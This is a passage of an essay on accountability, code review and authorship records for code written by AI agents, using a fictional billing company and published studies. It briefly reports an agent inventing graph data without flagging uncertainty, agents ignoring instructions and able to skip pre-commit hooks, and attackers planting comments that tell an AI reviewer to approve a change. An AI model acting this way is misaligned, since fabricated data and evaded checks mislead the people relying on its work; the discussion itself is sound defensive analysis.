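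That complaint is fair when it comes to finding a flaw's origin, but the line was already a poor guide because it appeared on a tenth of commits, so its absence meant very little. The complaint doesn't affect who answers for the patch, since the sign-off names the submitter whichever tools they used. The kernel now depends even more on submitters being competent and honest. According to the LWN report, Torvalds also wants to make it harder for new people to contribute, which is at least consistent with this reliance on submitters.

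A company can copy the kernel's sign-off requirement more easily than the conditions around it. A kernel contributor who doesn't understand a patch can often choose not to submit it. Nadia is under more pressure to submit her code, because she has a deadline and her manager has seen the demonstration.

### Nuclear software: the person directing the agent is the author

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used agents to extend TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. The researchers had to fit the agents into existing rules because TMAP8 follows NQA-1, an American quality standard for nuclear facilities that requires someone other than a program's originator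 to verify it.

Bhave and colleagues treat the person who directs the agent as the author, however much of the code the agent produced, so a second person must verify it. If the agent counted as the originator, the person who directed it could also approve the code, and the records would still show an independent check. The laboratory's quality plan requires the second person to be human, so a reviewing agent can help beforehand but can't replace them. The author is responsible for what the change contains, and the reviewer decides what happens to it.

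The researchers tried this on two new validation cases, which compare the program's output with published experiments. In the first, Claude Code left out a term for radiation damage that heals as the material warms up, so the model overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. The paper it was working from was ambiguous on this point. Automated checks alone didn't reveal the mistake, which the researchers found only through human review and extensive testing. In the second case, Codex had to read data points off a graph. It skipped some and made up others without flagging any uncertainty, so the researchers extracted the data by hand.

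Two cases can't show how often a second person catches an error. Conditions were also favorable in the validation case, which had experimental data to check against, while the invoice download had nothing similar. The missing term does show that the second person has to be able to think beyond the document the agent was given. Paul had the same task but compared the code only with itself.

The author rule can make people answer for work outside their specialty. One validation case took about six hours with an agent, compared with four to five days for an earlier one by an experienced contributor, though Bhave and colleagues caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The person using the agent had little previous familiarity with the physical model, but under the rule that person is the author and answers for the physics. As agents let people work faster outside their specialty, the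 arrangement depends more on the second person's knowledge.

The person who merges the code can also be independent while being a colleague of the person who submitted it. Lin Yang submitted the first validation case, and Pierre-Clément Simon, a fellow coauthor of the paper, merged it. A company the size of Nadia's could divide the work the same way.

### What developers say they own

Both rules assume that the named person will accept the role. Developers who use agents mostly do, although they disagree about how much of the code they need to read. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, November 2026) analyzed what four well-known programmers had written or recorded about their work with agents in 2025. All four held themselves fully accountable for the results.

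Armin Ronacher thinks developers are responsible for their code no matter who wrote it, so he considers every line his agent produces his own. Simon Willison thinks developers have to prove that the code they deliver works. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, says, "I'm not shipping code I don't understand." He sometimes lets an agent attempt a bug he can't solve, and if it succeeds, he studies the fix. If he still doesn't understand it, he removes it.

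Peter Steinberger reported running between three and eight agents at once. He watches their output go by and sometimes looks at key parts, but says "most code I don't read". He says he knows where the components are and how the system fits together, which is usually all he needs.

Hashimoto and Steinberger would both put their names to a change, but after a leak, only Hashimoto could tell the company why the code does what it does. Steinberger could explain how the feature fits into the product, but would have to ask an agent about the rest. Paul's review showed that someone who reads the code can still miss a flaw. Steinberger's knowledge of the system might have helped more than reading, if it had made him ask who can access an invoice. All four described their own ways of working a year ago, when agents were less reliable, and may work differently now.

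Ververs and colleagues then surveyed developers in August and September 2026. Of the 242 whose answers they kept, 171 used coding agents at least monthly. Users and non-users agreed almost unanimously that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes. Among the users, 86% said the final judgment on whether a change is ready to ship should belong mainly or entirely to a human.

They agreed much less about who should do the work behind such a judgment. When asked who should review a change for gaps, risks and problems, 36% of users chose mainly or only the human, 36% chose mainly or only the agent, and the rest chose both about equally. Many of these developers would apparently keep the decision for themselves but rely on an agent for much of the evidence. In addition, 36% (not necessarily the same people) agreed that they trust their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks.

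The sample isn't representative, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany. The researchers also asked who should do each task, and people may describe the division of labor they approve of more readily than the one they practice. Experiments on felt ownership address the separate question of whether people feel less responsible for code they didn't type. Still, the survey suggests that a company that names a responsible person for each change will meet little objection in principle. It will be harder for the company to make sure that this person has looked at the code.

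### An assignment for the billing service

Suppose the invented company adopts the nuclear rule, so whoever directs an agent is the author and answers for the change, and a second person has to approve it. It also moves the duty to fix flaws from the platform team to the team that owns the files. The company then has to apply these rules to hundreds of changes a week without holding a meeting about each one.

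It starts with file-path ownership. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS matches path patterns to people or teams. When a pull request changes a matching file, GitHub asks the owner for a review. The kernel has a comparable list of maintainers, which a script searches to find out who should receive a patch. Nadia's company combines its list with three risk tiers:

| Files | Owner | Tier | What a merge needs |
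|---|---|---|---|
| Login, permissions, payments | Billing team | High | Approval from the billing team and the security team |
| Web pages, downloads | Web team | Medium | Approval from one web team member who didn't direct the agent |
| Help texts, translations | Web team | Low | Passing automated checks |
| Ownership file, merge settings | Head of engineering | High | Approval from the head of engineering and the security team |

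This system doesn't catch the flaw in the invoice download. The agent put the new function beside the price-list function, in the downloads folder, so Paul, who is on the web team, reviews and approves it as before. The danger came from the records the function reads, which its path doesn't show. The company could treat all code that reads clinic records as high risk, but a path rule can enforce that only if all such reads go through one module. In that case the module's owner could build the clinic check into it, and Nadia's agent wouldn't have had to add it.

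If several patterns in an ownership file match the same file, GitHub applies the last one, so someone who adds a broad rule at the bottom can take the payments folder away from the billing team without naming that folder. If a line lists two teams, approval from either is enough, so the company needs a separate rule to require the security team's approval.

The tiers depend on how the company defines risk. NQA-1 grades its controls by how much safety depends on the software. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of a submission a tool generated. The nuclear approach seems better for security, since a short change like the invoice download can be risky and a large batch of generated translations may be harmless. The amount generated still helps in estimating how long a proper review will take.

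Code tends to end up in too low a tier. The people who choose the tiers are often the people whose work a high tier delays, and a folder that was harmless when classified may later gain an upload form. Letting the agent classify its own change is worse, because an agent that overlooks the need for a permission check will probably also overlook that the change is risky. The company should at least record the tier of the code behind every flaw it finds, and raise the tier of any folder where flaws keep appearing.

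A project should not rely on telling the agent about the rules, because Bhave and colleagues found that agents neglected written instructions during long sessions. They recommend enforcing essential requirements with pre-commit hooks, which are scripts that run before Git, the version-control program, records a commit. They also require branch protection, which controls who can merge into the main code. Branch protection is the stronger safeguard here, since anyone making a commit, including an agent that can run commands, can skip a pre-commit hook with a single Git option.

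Each agent account should then have a named person who can change the agent's instructions, limit what it can access and switch it off. Nadia remains the author of the code when she requests the task, but if the task starts automatically, the author is the person named for the account.

An account doesn't reliably show who wrote or requested a change. If an agent works through Nadia's own account, the platform can't distinguish its changes from hers. If the agent has its own account, a rule against approving one's own pull request may not stop Nadia from approving changes she asked for, because the request and the approval come from different accounts. That would reopen the loophole that Bhave and colleagues closed, so the pull request has to name the requester and the merge rule has to bar that person from approving it. One named person also can't check 300 pull requests a week from an agent's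 account, so the company would do better to cap the agent's output at what that person can check, or divide the work among several people.

Some low-tier changes will merge without human approval, and the company needs a rule for these too. It could hold the person who turned on automatic merging for a folder responsible for every change merged that way. The permission would expire after three months unless that person read a random sample of recent merges and then renewed it. An automated reviewer's approval doesn't count as a person's, even if the pull request page displays it as one.

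The rule can fail at renewal if a busy person renews without reading the sample. Even reading it may not catch many flaws. If one merge in 200 contains a flaw, a random sample of 20 has roughly a 10% chance of including one, and the reader still has to recognize it. The sample is more useful for noticing that the folder now receives a kind of change nobody anticipated. The rule also needs a provision for emergencies, because an administrator who bypasses the checks in an emergency rarely arranges a review afterward. The bypass could automatically open a review task in that administrator's name, due the next working day.

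When Nadia takes a job elsewhere, the transfer rule requires her manager to name a successor for her agent accounts, automatic-merge permissions and unfinished repairs before her access ends. Until a successor accepts, the manager owns all three and automatic merging stops. The ownership file lists teams instead of individuals, so one resignation doesn't leave a folder without an owner.

Reorganizations cause more trouble than resignations because they don't trigger a departure process that would prompt someone to update the ownership file. A team can dissolve while its name stays in the file, and GitHub assigns no owner if the listed team no longer exists. The Linux kernel's list of maintainers marks code that currently has no maintainer as "Orphan". Marking code this way is safer than leaving an outdated name, since the company can block merges to a folder it knows has no owner.

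Even after a prompt transfer, Nadia's successor has the accounts and the duty to answer for the code, but never saw her request and may never have opened the invoice code. In a team that works the way Steinberger describes, Nadia might not have read much of it herself. The successor needs time to go through the high-tier code before accepting responsibility, and a manager who is short of staff will be tempted to treat the handover as complete once the name has been changed.

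## Reviewing pull requests written by agents

Paul's approval protects the clinics only if his review can find the flaw. Checking the changed lines for mistakes wasn't enough. A security review has to begin by establishing who could reach a feature and misuse it, what they can send to it, and what the company allows them to see. The reviewer then checks whether every path through the code enforces that limit, including the paths that run when a request fails. Siddiq and colleagues note that security changes also involve cryptography, configuration settings and compatibility with older versions, and that mistakes in any of these can get past both tests and scanners.

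If Nadia had written the invoice download herself, Paul could have asked her how the code knows that an invoice belongs to the clinic. She would have pointed to the check or realized that she had forgotten it. Nadia can still tell him what the feature is for, but it was the agent that chose to model it on the price list. The agent can answer within seconds, though not necessarily with the real reason. It might reply that only logged-in users can download invoices, and Paul might accept this because it is true, even though it doesn't answer his question. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant in a laboratory experiment who said, "I can ask a human coder about their ideas," but didn't know how GitHub Copilot had arrived at its code.

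Some of this is recoverable if Nadia has to write down, before the agent starts, who may use the feature and whose data it may show. Paul can then check the code against what she wrote.

### Pull requests labeled as security work

Siddiq and colleagues searched for security terms in the titles and descriptions of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the smaller AIDev set, and read the 2,598 that matched. They confirmed 1,293 as security-related, or 3.85% of the total. Only 506 of these fix a vulnerability. Another 554 add a security feature, such as a login system, and most of the rest update outside components or change settings.

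Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related pull requests they closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The median security-related one stayed open for 3.9 hours, while the median for the others was about seven minutes. Security-related pull requests also drew an average of 2.5 comments instead of 1.0. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people examine agents' security work more strictly, but their own breakdown by the length of the description accounts for much of the gap in merge rates:

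| Length of description | Security-related: share merged | Other: share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% of 125 | 84.6% of 10,175 |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% of 153 | 84.1% of 11,220 |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% of 852 | 60.2% of 8,759 |

Three quarters of the security-related pull requests have long descriptions, and maintainers often reject pull requests with long descriptions, whatever the subject. If maintainers had merged security-related pull requests at the same rates as others with descriptions of similar length, they would have merged about 66%. Description length accounts for roughly 11 points of the 16-percentage-point gap in merge rates, and security and all other factors account for the remaining 5.

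Maintainers merged 79.2% of 634 security-related pull requests by human developers and 83.5% of those developers' other pull requests, a gap of 4.3 points. Siddiq and colleagues calculate that the security penalty is 3.7 times larger for agents, but they use the agents' gap of 15.8 points before adjusting for length. After that adjustment, the agents' gap is about the same as the human one, which isn't adjusted. The human pull requests also come from only 198 of the 520 projects with agent security work. Maintainers do reject agents' security work more often than people's, but there is little evidence that security makes them especially suspicious of agents.

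Some pull requests seem to close too quickly to have been properly reviewed. Half of Codex's security-related pull requests closed within about four minutes, and maintainers merged 86.6% of those they closed. Four minutes is enough to read a short change, but not to trace permissions through an application. The developer may have read the code in Codex before opening the pull request, but the records wouldn't show that. Copilot's security-related pull requests typically took 18 hours to close, and maintainers merged only about half. Their descriptions had a median of 336 words, compared with 42 for Codex, so the two agents were probably submitting different kinds of work.

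Closing times also varied by type of change. Pull requests that added security features took a median of ten hours to close, while those that changed configuration or compliance rules took 52 minutes. The short reviews may not be safe, since a single setting can make a private store of files public.

Rejected security pull requests had longer titles than merged ones and changed more lines, an average of 2,720 compared with 1,873. Words such as "password" in the title made almost no difference. Siddiq and colleagues also trained several programs to predict rejection from the information available at submission. The most accurate was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing "merged". The researchers infer that much of the decision depends on things outside the text, such as the reviewer's experience, the project's habits and how much the maintainers trust whoever runs the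 agent.

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 of the same 33,596 pull requests and ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one finding. Their breakdown by agent and outcome implies that new findings appeared in 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (about 14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (about 13%). If maintainers had been filtering out the flaws that Semgrep can detect, the rate should be noticeably lower for merged pull requests than for rejected ones, but the two rates are about the same.

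The most common weakness, at 36% of the 853 findings, was an inefficient regular expression, a text-matching pattern that can take so long to process an attacker's input that the server stops responding. But 289 of those 306 findings came from rejected Copilot pull requests, and only 15 pull requests in that group had any findings. The second most common weakness was command injection, where an attacker's text runs as an operating system command. Most of those findings also came from rejected Copilot pull requests.

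Path traversal, where a manipulated file name gives access to files outside the permitted folder, deserves more attention than its 10% share suggests. At least 57 of its 87 findings were in code that maintainers merged, though some are surely false alarms.

The maintainers' reasons for rejection rarely show whether they found a security flaw. They closed 38.8% of the 219 rejected pull requests without explanation, and another 12.3% were closed after inactivity, often automatically. Bugs or broken compatibility accounted for 10.5% of the rejections, poor design for 5.9%, and missing or failing tests for 4.1%. Maintainers cited distrust of AI-written code in only 1.8%. None of the 14 categories is "introduces a vulnerability", although a reviewer who spotted one would presumably have called it a bug. With other measured factors equal, the odds of acceptance were about ten times as high for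 someone whose earlier pull requests had all succeeded as for someone with no successes.

### Why the two counts differ

The gap between 1,293 and 675 comes mostly from the search terms. Siddiq and colleagues included "authentication", "password", "token" and "encryption", so they found new login systems as well as fixes. Rabbi and colleagues searched mainly for names of flaws and attacks, such as "injection", "race condition" and "bypass". Their search produced 1,047 candidates, fewer than the 1,293 Siddiq and colleagues had left after checking.

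The checks differed too. Two researchers made the final selection for the larger set. For the smaller one, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each title and description and rejected 372 candidates. Rabbi and colleagues then checked a sample of the pull requests that Gemini had accepted, but not the rejected ones, so nobody knows how many it wrongly removed. (They also report two different figures for how well the human checkers agreed, 0.79 and 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.)

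Counting only formal identifiers would give yet another result. In *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) plan to compare explicit references such as CVE numbers with ordinary phrases such as "unauthorized access", because a search for identifiers alone misses those phrases.

None of these searches would find Nadia's pull request, because its description says that clinics can now download invoices and doesn't mention security. The studies show how maintainers treat changes that do mention security, where the mention itself warns the reviewer.

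### Changes that nobody discusses

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that 5,015 of 7,191 agent pull requests to popular Python projects had no comments. It also reported that 98.53% of the 4,762 pull requests that maintainers had merged or rejected caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities that Semgrep detected.

The figure is less reassuring about unreviewed code than it seems. It compares totals, so a pull request that adds one vulnerability and removes another counts as no change. Among Cursor's merged silent pull requests, 9.8% introduced a finding of one type, and the same share fixed a finding of that type. Hasan and colleagues attribute such matches to coincidence, but moved code might also produce them. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests, so the result mostly describes Codex. At a rate like the 1.7% of commits that Liu and colleagues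 found, nearly all changes would look harmless whether or not anyone had read them.

A lack of review comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code. An approved pull request with no comments looks the same whether the maintainer read every line or only glanced at the title.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes research on the pull requests that do get attention. In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Another study found that people in these reviews often steered the agent instead of judging its work independently. Under the rules at Nadia's company, a reviewer who tells the agent how to rewrite a function has directed it, and so becomes one of the code's authors. Somebody else would then have to approve the result.

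### Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code

Tang and colleagues tested whether people check code differently when they know where it came from. They chose prompts that made Copilot produce typical errors, then gave 28 participants three small Java projects containing the resulting code. Half were told beforehand that Copilot had written it. Everyone had 20 minutes per project to find and fix the bugs, while an eye tracker and the code editor recorded what they looked at and did.

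The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the other group 44.6%. Informed participants did better on eight of the 12 bugs, worse on one and equally well on three. They also made more searches for where a piece of code was defined or used (4.6 per task, compared with 2.8) and reported putting in more effort. Of the 14 participants who weren't told, 11 said afterward that they hadn't realized a machine had written the code.

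The difference in repairs is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and the difference in searching isn't significant. Most participants were students, none of the bugs was a security flaw, and the tool is now several generations old. The informed group also tended to use Copilot more while making repairs, which might explain part of its success. The result is promising, but the experiment was small and didn't measure how many vulnerabilities a label would catch.

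The uninformed participants mostly assumed a person had written the code. But at a company where agents write nearly all the code, reviewers already assume an agent wrote it, and a label on almost every pull request can't help them decide where to look more carefully.

### When there is too much to read

A determined reviewer still needs time, and agents can use it up very quickly. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 automated Claude workflows in May 2026 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, and described the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days, with Sumner supervising. (Bun belongs to Anthropic, where Sumner works, so this is an insider's account of a success for the company's product.)

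AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour and never more than 400 in one review, because reviewers find fewer defects as the amount of code grows. The pull request added more than a million lines, which would take over 2,500 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Even 535,000 lines would take about 1,340 hours, or 15 people reading eight hours a day for the same 11 days. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take a reviewer more than three hours to read.

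Sumner also relied on Bun's existing test suite, which had about a million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version as well as the old. He relied on Rust's compiler too, which refuses to build programs with certain memory errors that had caused many of Bun's crashes. Two more Claude sessions reviewed each change. They saw only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

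One of these reviewers caught a change that gave a library a block of memory to release later, but also released the memory immediately. The code compiled without errors or warnings, but the library would have kept using the released memory and then released it a second time.

Little of what Sumner read was code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and read over the resulting guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then watched the output for problems, and when he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

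The AI reviews were not enough on their own. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translated code still had about 1,600 compiler errors after the two reviews, and Claude took around 12 hours to fix them. The errors aren't surprising, since Sumner had told the agents not to run the compiler during translation, but they show how much the project depended on checks that build and run the program.

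In July, Willison found traces of the Rust version inside Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Such wide use is good evidence that the translation works, but much weaker evidence that it is secure. Rust's protections are also weaker in code marked "unsafe", and Sumner planned to reduce the amount of that code later.

Few companies could copy the method for ordinary features. A translated program can be checked against the old one because both should do the same thing, but Nadia's invoice download had no older version to compare with. Even a perfect translation would preserve a missing permission check, and the old tests would pass. The Linux kernel's rule that the submitter must review all AI-generated code would have kept Sumner's pull request out.

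### What each kind of check misses

Having a person read all the code can catch the widest range of flaws, because a person can notice that a rule is missing even when nobody wrote it down. Human review helped to find the missing term in the nuclear software. But Paul read everything and missed the flaw, and the merged pull requests that Rabbi and colleagues scanned had passed whatever review their projects gave them. AgileConnection's recommendation also implies that reading more code can make each reading worse. If a company requires its staff to read more code in full than they can absorb, they will approve it without what I would consider a review.

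Reviewing by risk tier lets teams focus their limited time on the code where a mistake would do the most harm. If agents produced 100,000 lines a week, reading all of them at 400 lines an hour would take 250 hours, while reading the riskiest 5% would take 12.5. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that large organizations were short of review time even before agents arrived, so it is hard to avoid being selective. But code wrongly rated as low risk gets the least attention, as happened with the invoice download.

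Static analysis costs little per change and applies its rules consistently, so it makes sense to run it on everything, but it finds only what those rules describe. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested the scanner CodeQL on 90 pieces of AI-generated C and Python code, each with a flaw that the researchers had proved to exist using Z3, a program that solves logical constraints. CodeQL detected none of the flaws, even with its extended security rules switched on. The researchers chose flaws that suit mathematical proof, so the scanner would surely do better on a more typical mix of flaws.

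An AI reviewer can consider a much wider range of problems than a scanner and can review code as fast as agents write it. Companies often use the same product to write and review code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent pull requests and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In about 84% of those cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The data doesn't cover human reviews, which some of these pull requests may also have had.

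Models overlook some of the same flaws when reviewing code as when writing it, but they can usually recognize their own vulnerable code when asked to check it. *Broken by Default* gave 89 of the flawed pieces of code back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models correctly identified 70 as vulnerable (78.7%), close to the roughly 70% in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

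Those detection rates probably make the models look like better reviewers than they are. Every piece of code in the *Broken by Default* test contained a flaw, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Paul would soon stop reading the alarms from a reviewer that flagged every pull request. The test also can't show whether the 19 missed flaws were hard for any model to find or only for the models that missed them, because no other model reviewed the same code.

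A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches flaws the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 21% of flaws, about 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 21% do when they miss the same flaws. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for AI review with people handling the riskier changes, concedes that blind spots may coincide when one family of models both writes and reviews the code. It recommends using several reviewers based on different models. That seems sensible, but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb leave shared blind spots to future work, and their data couldn't settle the question because different products may run on the same model.

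Separate sessions, like those Sumner used, keep the reviewer from simply accepting the writer's reasoning, because the reviewer never sees it. But both sessions still have any habits they share from training, and the reviewer may lack information it needs. For example, a reviewer that sees only the changed lines of the invoice download can't know that clinics must not read each other's bills. Giving every reviewer, human or AI, a written statement of which users may see which data would probably help with this, but using a different company's model wouldn't.

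According to *The End of Code Review*, human reviewers typically admit when they are unsure, while an AI reviewer may approve a change without any sign of doubt. An attacker can also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the submitted code, for example in a comment telling it to approve the change. Even a correct warning achieves nothing if the code is merged anyway. Jarmak distinguishes advisory reviews from gates that can stop a change, and many AI reviews are advisory.

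A company can compare these options itself by putting vulnerabilities it has already repaired back into copies of the old code and submitting the results to its scanner, its AI reviewers and a few willing colleagues. Including harmless changes in the same batch would show how often each reviewer raises a false alarm. The most useful result would be the list of flaws that every reviewer missed. If most of those flaws come from missing permission checks, a shared module that enforces the clinic rule would help the billing company more than another reviewer.

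## Recording which code an agent wrote

If a flaw gets past every reviewer, someone at the billing company will eventually want to know where the invoice function came from. Git's "blame" command lists the last commit to change each line and that commit's author. If the agent worked through Nadia's account, the command gives her name. It doesn't show that an agent wrote the line, that her request was two sentences long, or that the agent modeled the function on the price list.

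A company can record those things in several ways, but only while the work is happening.

| Record | What it shows | Who can change it | After a squash merge | After someone copies or edits the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request label | A person or tool marked the whole proposal as agent work | Anyone allowed to manage pull requests | Stays on the pull request | Doesn't follow the code |
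| Agent's own account | The agent's service opened the pull request | The platform's operator | Stays on the pull request, though the new commit may name someone else | Doesn't follow the code |
| Commit trailer | A person or tool added a line to the message | Anyone who can rewrite the commit | May disappear, or may end up covering everyone's work | Stays with the old commit |
| Git note (text attached to a commit but stored outside it) | Whatever its writer put there | Anyone who can upload notes | Lost unless a tool copies it | Stays with the old commit |
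| Line-level map | Which prompt produced which lines | Anyone who can write to its storage | Depends on the tool | Can follow small edits, and sometimes copies |
| Session log | The conversation and the agent's actions | Whoever holds the file | Intact, but the link to the code may break | Intact, with the same risk |
| Signed statement | The holder of a key vouched for this exact content | Only the key holder can issue a new version | Still refers to the old commits | Covers only the original version |

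### Labels, accounts and trailers

A label covers a whole pull request, which may contain several people's work, so it can't show who wrote which lines. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45.1% of Claude Code's merged pull requests went through further changes.

A missing label is even weaker evidence of who wrote the code. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 (5%) of 6,618 pull requests that the AIDev collection lists as human. Sometimes the people involved disagree about how much AI was used. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was likely AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the comment. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits carried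 no agent signature, so the record doesn't show who was right.

An agent that runs on its maker's servers often has its own account, as Copilot and Devin do. GitHub checks the login of whoever opens a pull request, so the account is decent evidence of where the pull request came from. The author name in a commit is weaker evidence, because Git copies it from a setting that anyone can edit.

Claude Code normally commits under the developer's name. According to Ghaleb, the co-author trailer was the only way to identify its pull requests for the AIDev collection, so all 458 in his data have it. Kraishan's figures for Claude Code come from the same collection and therefore cover only developers who left the trailer on.

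A trailer is ordinary text. GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors* tells developers to type a line with the co-author's name and email address below the commit message, and nothing checks that the co-author took part. If Nadia deletes the line before she shares the commit, nobody else will know it was there.

Squash merges obscure which code an agent wrote, even when everyone is honest. Suppose Nadia wrote four commits and an agent wrote the fifth. The combined commit may have the agent's trailer, which then appears to apply to all five, or no trailer if the person merging removes it while tidying the message.

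### What the products record by default

Unless a developer changes the settings, the toolmaker decides what gets recorded. By default, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code adds a trailer naming the model in use at the time of the commit, which may not be the model that wrote the code. If the developer switches models halfway through, the trailer names the later model. If a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) makes the commit, the trailer names the subagent's model.

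Setting the attribution text to an empty string removes the trailer. A developer's instructions, such as a line in the project's CLAUDE.md file, also override the default. A company can prevent that by fixing the text in managed settings, which it deploys to all its developers.

For sessions in the cloud or under remote control, Claude Code also instructs the model to add a link to the session. That link would help an investigator far more than the model's name would. But the link appears only if the model follows the instruction, and Bhave and colleagues found that agents neglected instructions during long sessions.

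The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex has a comparable setting. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, recommends storing it in the repository so that it applies to the whole team. He also shows how to tag commits from automated pipelines while leaving exploratory work untagged. At a company that did this, a missing tag would be weak evidence that a person wrote the code, because exploratory code sometimes ends up in the product.

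Cursor labels commits differently depending on where the agent runs, so one developer's commits can carry different records. Its local agents add "Made-with: Cursor", as the company explained in the forum thread *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*, so a search for "Co-authored-by" won't find their commits. Its cloud agents commit under Cursor's own identity and list the developer as co-author, according to another thread, *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*. The editor and the command-line tool have separate attribution settings, which confused the developer who started the thread *Attribution settings not working*.

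The worst case so far involved Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, which in March 2026 gained a setting, off by default, that adds Copilot as a co-author. In April, a product manager changed the default to the broadest option and a colleague merged the change without a release note, It's FOSS reported. Developers began finding Copilot's name on their commits even when they hadn't used it, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. heise online's *WTF* describes users who deleted the line by hand, including one who found it back in the commit message after publishing. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119.

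A Copilot trailer from that spring is therefore poor evidence that Copilot wrote any of the code. Most discussion of trailers concerns missing ones, but an investigator also has to allow for false ones, and for a period when a default changed without any action by the developer.

Missing co-author trailers are probably even more common. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found 4,738 GitHub repositories that contained instructions or settings for an agent. Only 3,392 of these had any commit crediting an AI tool as co-author. Some developers of the other 28% may have set up an agent and hardly used it, but others presumably used one that left no trailer.

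### Tracing a line to a prompt

A Git note can hold more information than a commit trailer, and adding a note doesn't change the commit. But Git doesn't share notes automatically, so a note may exist only on the laptop where it was created.

*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses notes to connect each line of agent-written code to the conversation that produced it. The tool saves a snapshot of the developer's version just before the agent edits any files and another afterward, and the difference between the two is the agent's work. These snapshots are stored in a hidden part of the repository, outside the normal history. When the developer commits, a hook (a script that runs at a fixed event) attaches a note linking the commit to its snapshots. The hook drops snapshots with no changes to the committed files, so abandoned experiments stay private.

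Tracybot also has to select which part of the conversation to keep. The prompt that triggers a code change is often something like "go ahead", which is uninformative on its own. Two older tools, Git AI and Cursor Blame, link a line of code to the whole session, which may cover several unrelated tasks. Tracybot keeps the final prompt, the planning prompts before it and the agent's replies. With Claude Code and Codex, it keeps up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. If Nadia had mentioned clinic permissions seven prompts earlier, the record would omit it.

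When people edit the agent's code, Tracybot compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences designed for judging translations. If the similarity is above 0.75, the agent remains the recorded author. This works well for renaming and reformatting, but it can fail badly for security, because changing one comparison symbol in a long line may introduce a vulnerability while barely affecting the similarity. The map would then attribute a person's mistake to the agent.

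In a survey of 24 people, over 83% agreed with Tracybot's attribution in four of five scenarios. They judged screenshots without having used the tool, and 19 of them had at most two years of professional experience. Some thought a choice between "human" and "agent" was too simple for code that both had worked on.

The invoice flaw is a missing check, so there is no line for a line-level map to attribute. The map would still be useful, because clicking on the lines around the gap would bring up Nadia's request, in which she never specified which clinic may download what.

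When a developer amends a commit or rebases it (replays it onto a newer version of the code), Tracybot attaches a new note to the rewritten commit. But its hooks run on the developer's machine, so a squash merge on GitHub's servers wouldn't trigger them. *agentdiff 0.1.25*, another recording tool, gives each record an identifier separate from the commit's, so the record can remain after the commit it first described is gone.

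Agentdiff follows Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft open format for such records. Cognition, which makes Devin, and Google's Jules team helped to draft it, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*. According to Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), the format allows four kinds of contributor (human, AI, mixed and unknown) and lets each tool decide how to store the records. The "unknown" option is useful because a missing record otherwise tends to count as human.

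Line numbers in Agent Trace refer to the version of the file at the time of recording. A record can also include a content hash, a short code computed from the exact text. Morph's *Agent Trace* explains that the hash still identifies the lines after they move to another file. But changing a single character changes the hash, so it finds only moved code and exact copies. When an agent copies a flawed function, it usually changes the names, so the hash won't match.

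Recording of this kind is probably still rare. Much of it depends on hooks, and Galster and colleagues found them in only 101 of their 4,738 repositories. (Developers can also install hooks privately, which the repository wouldn't show.)

### Session logs and signed statements

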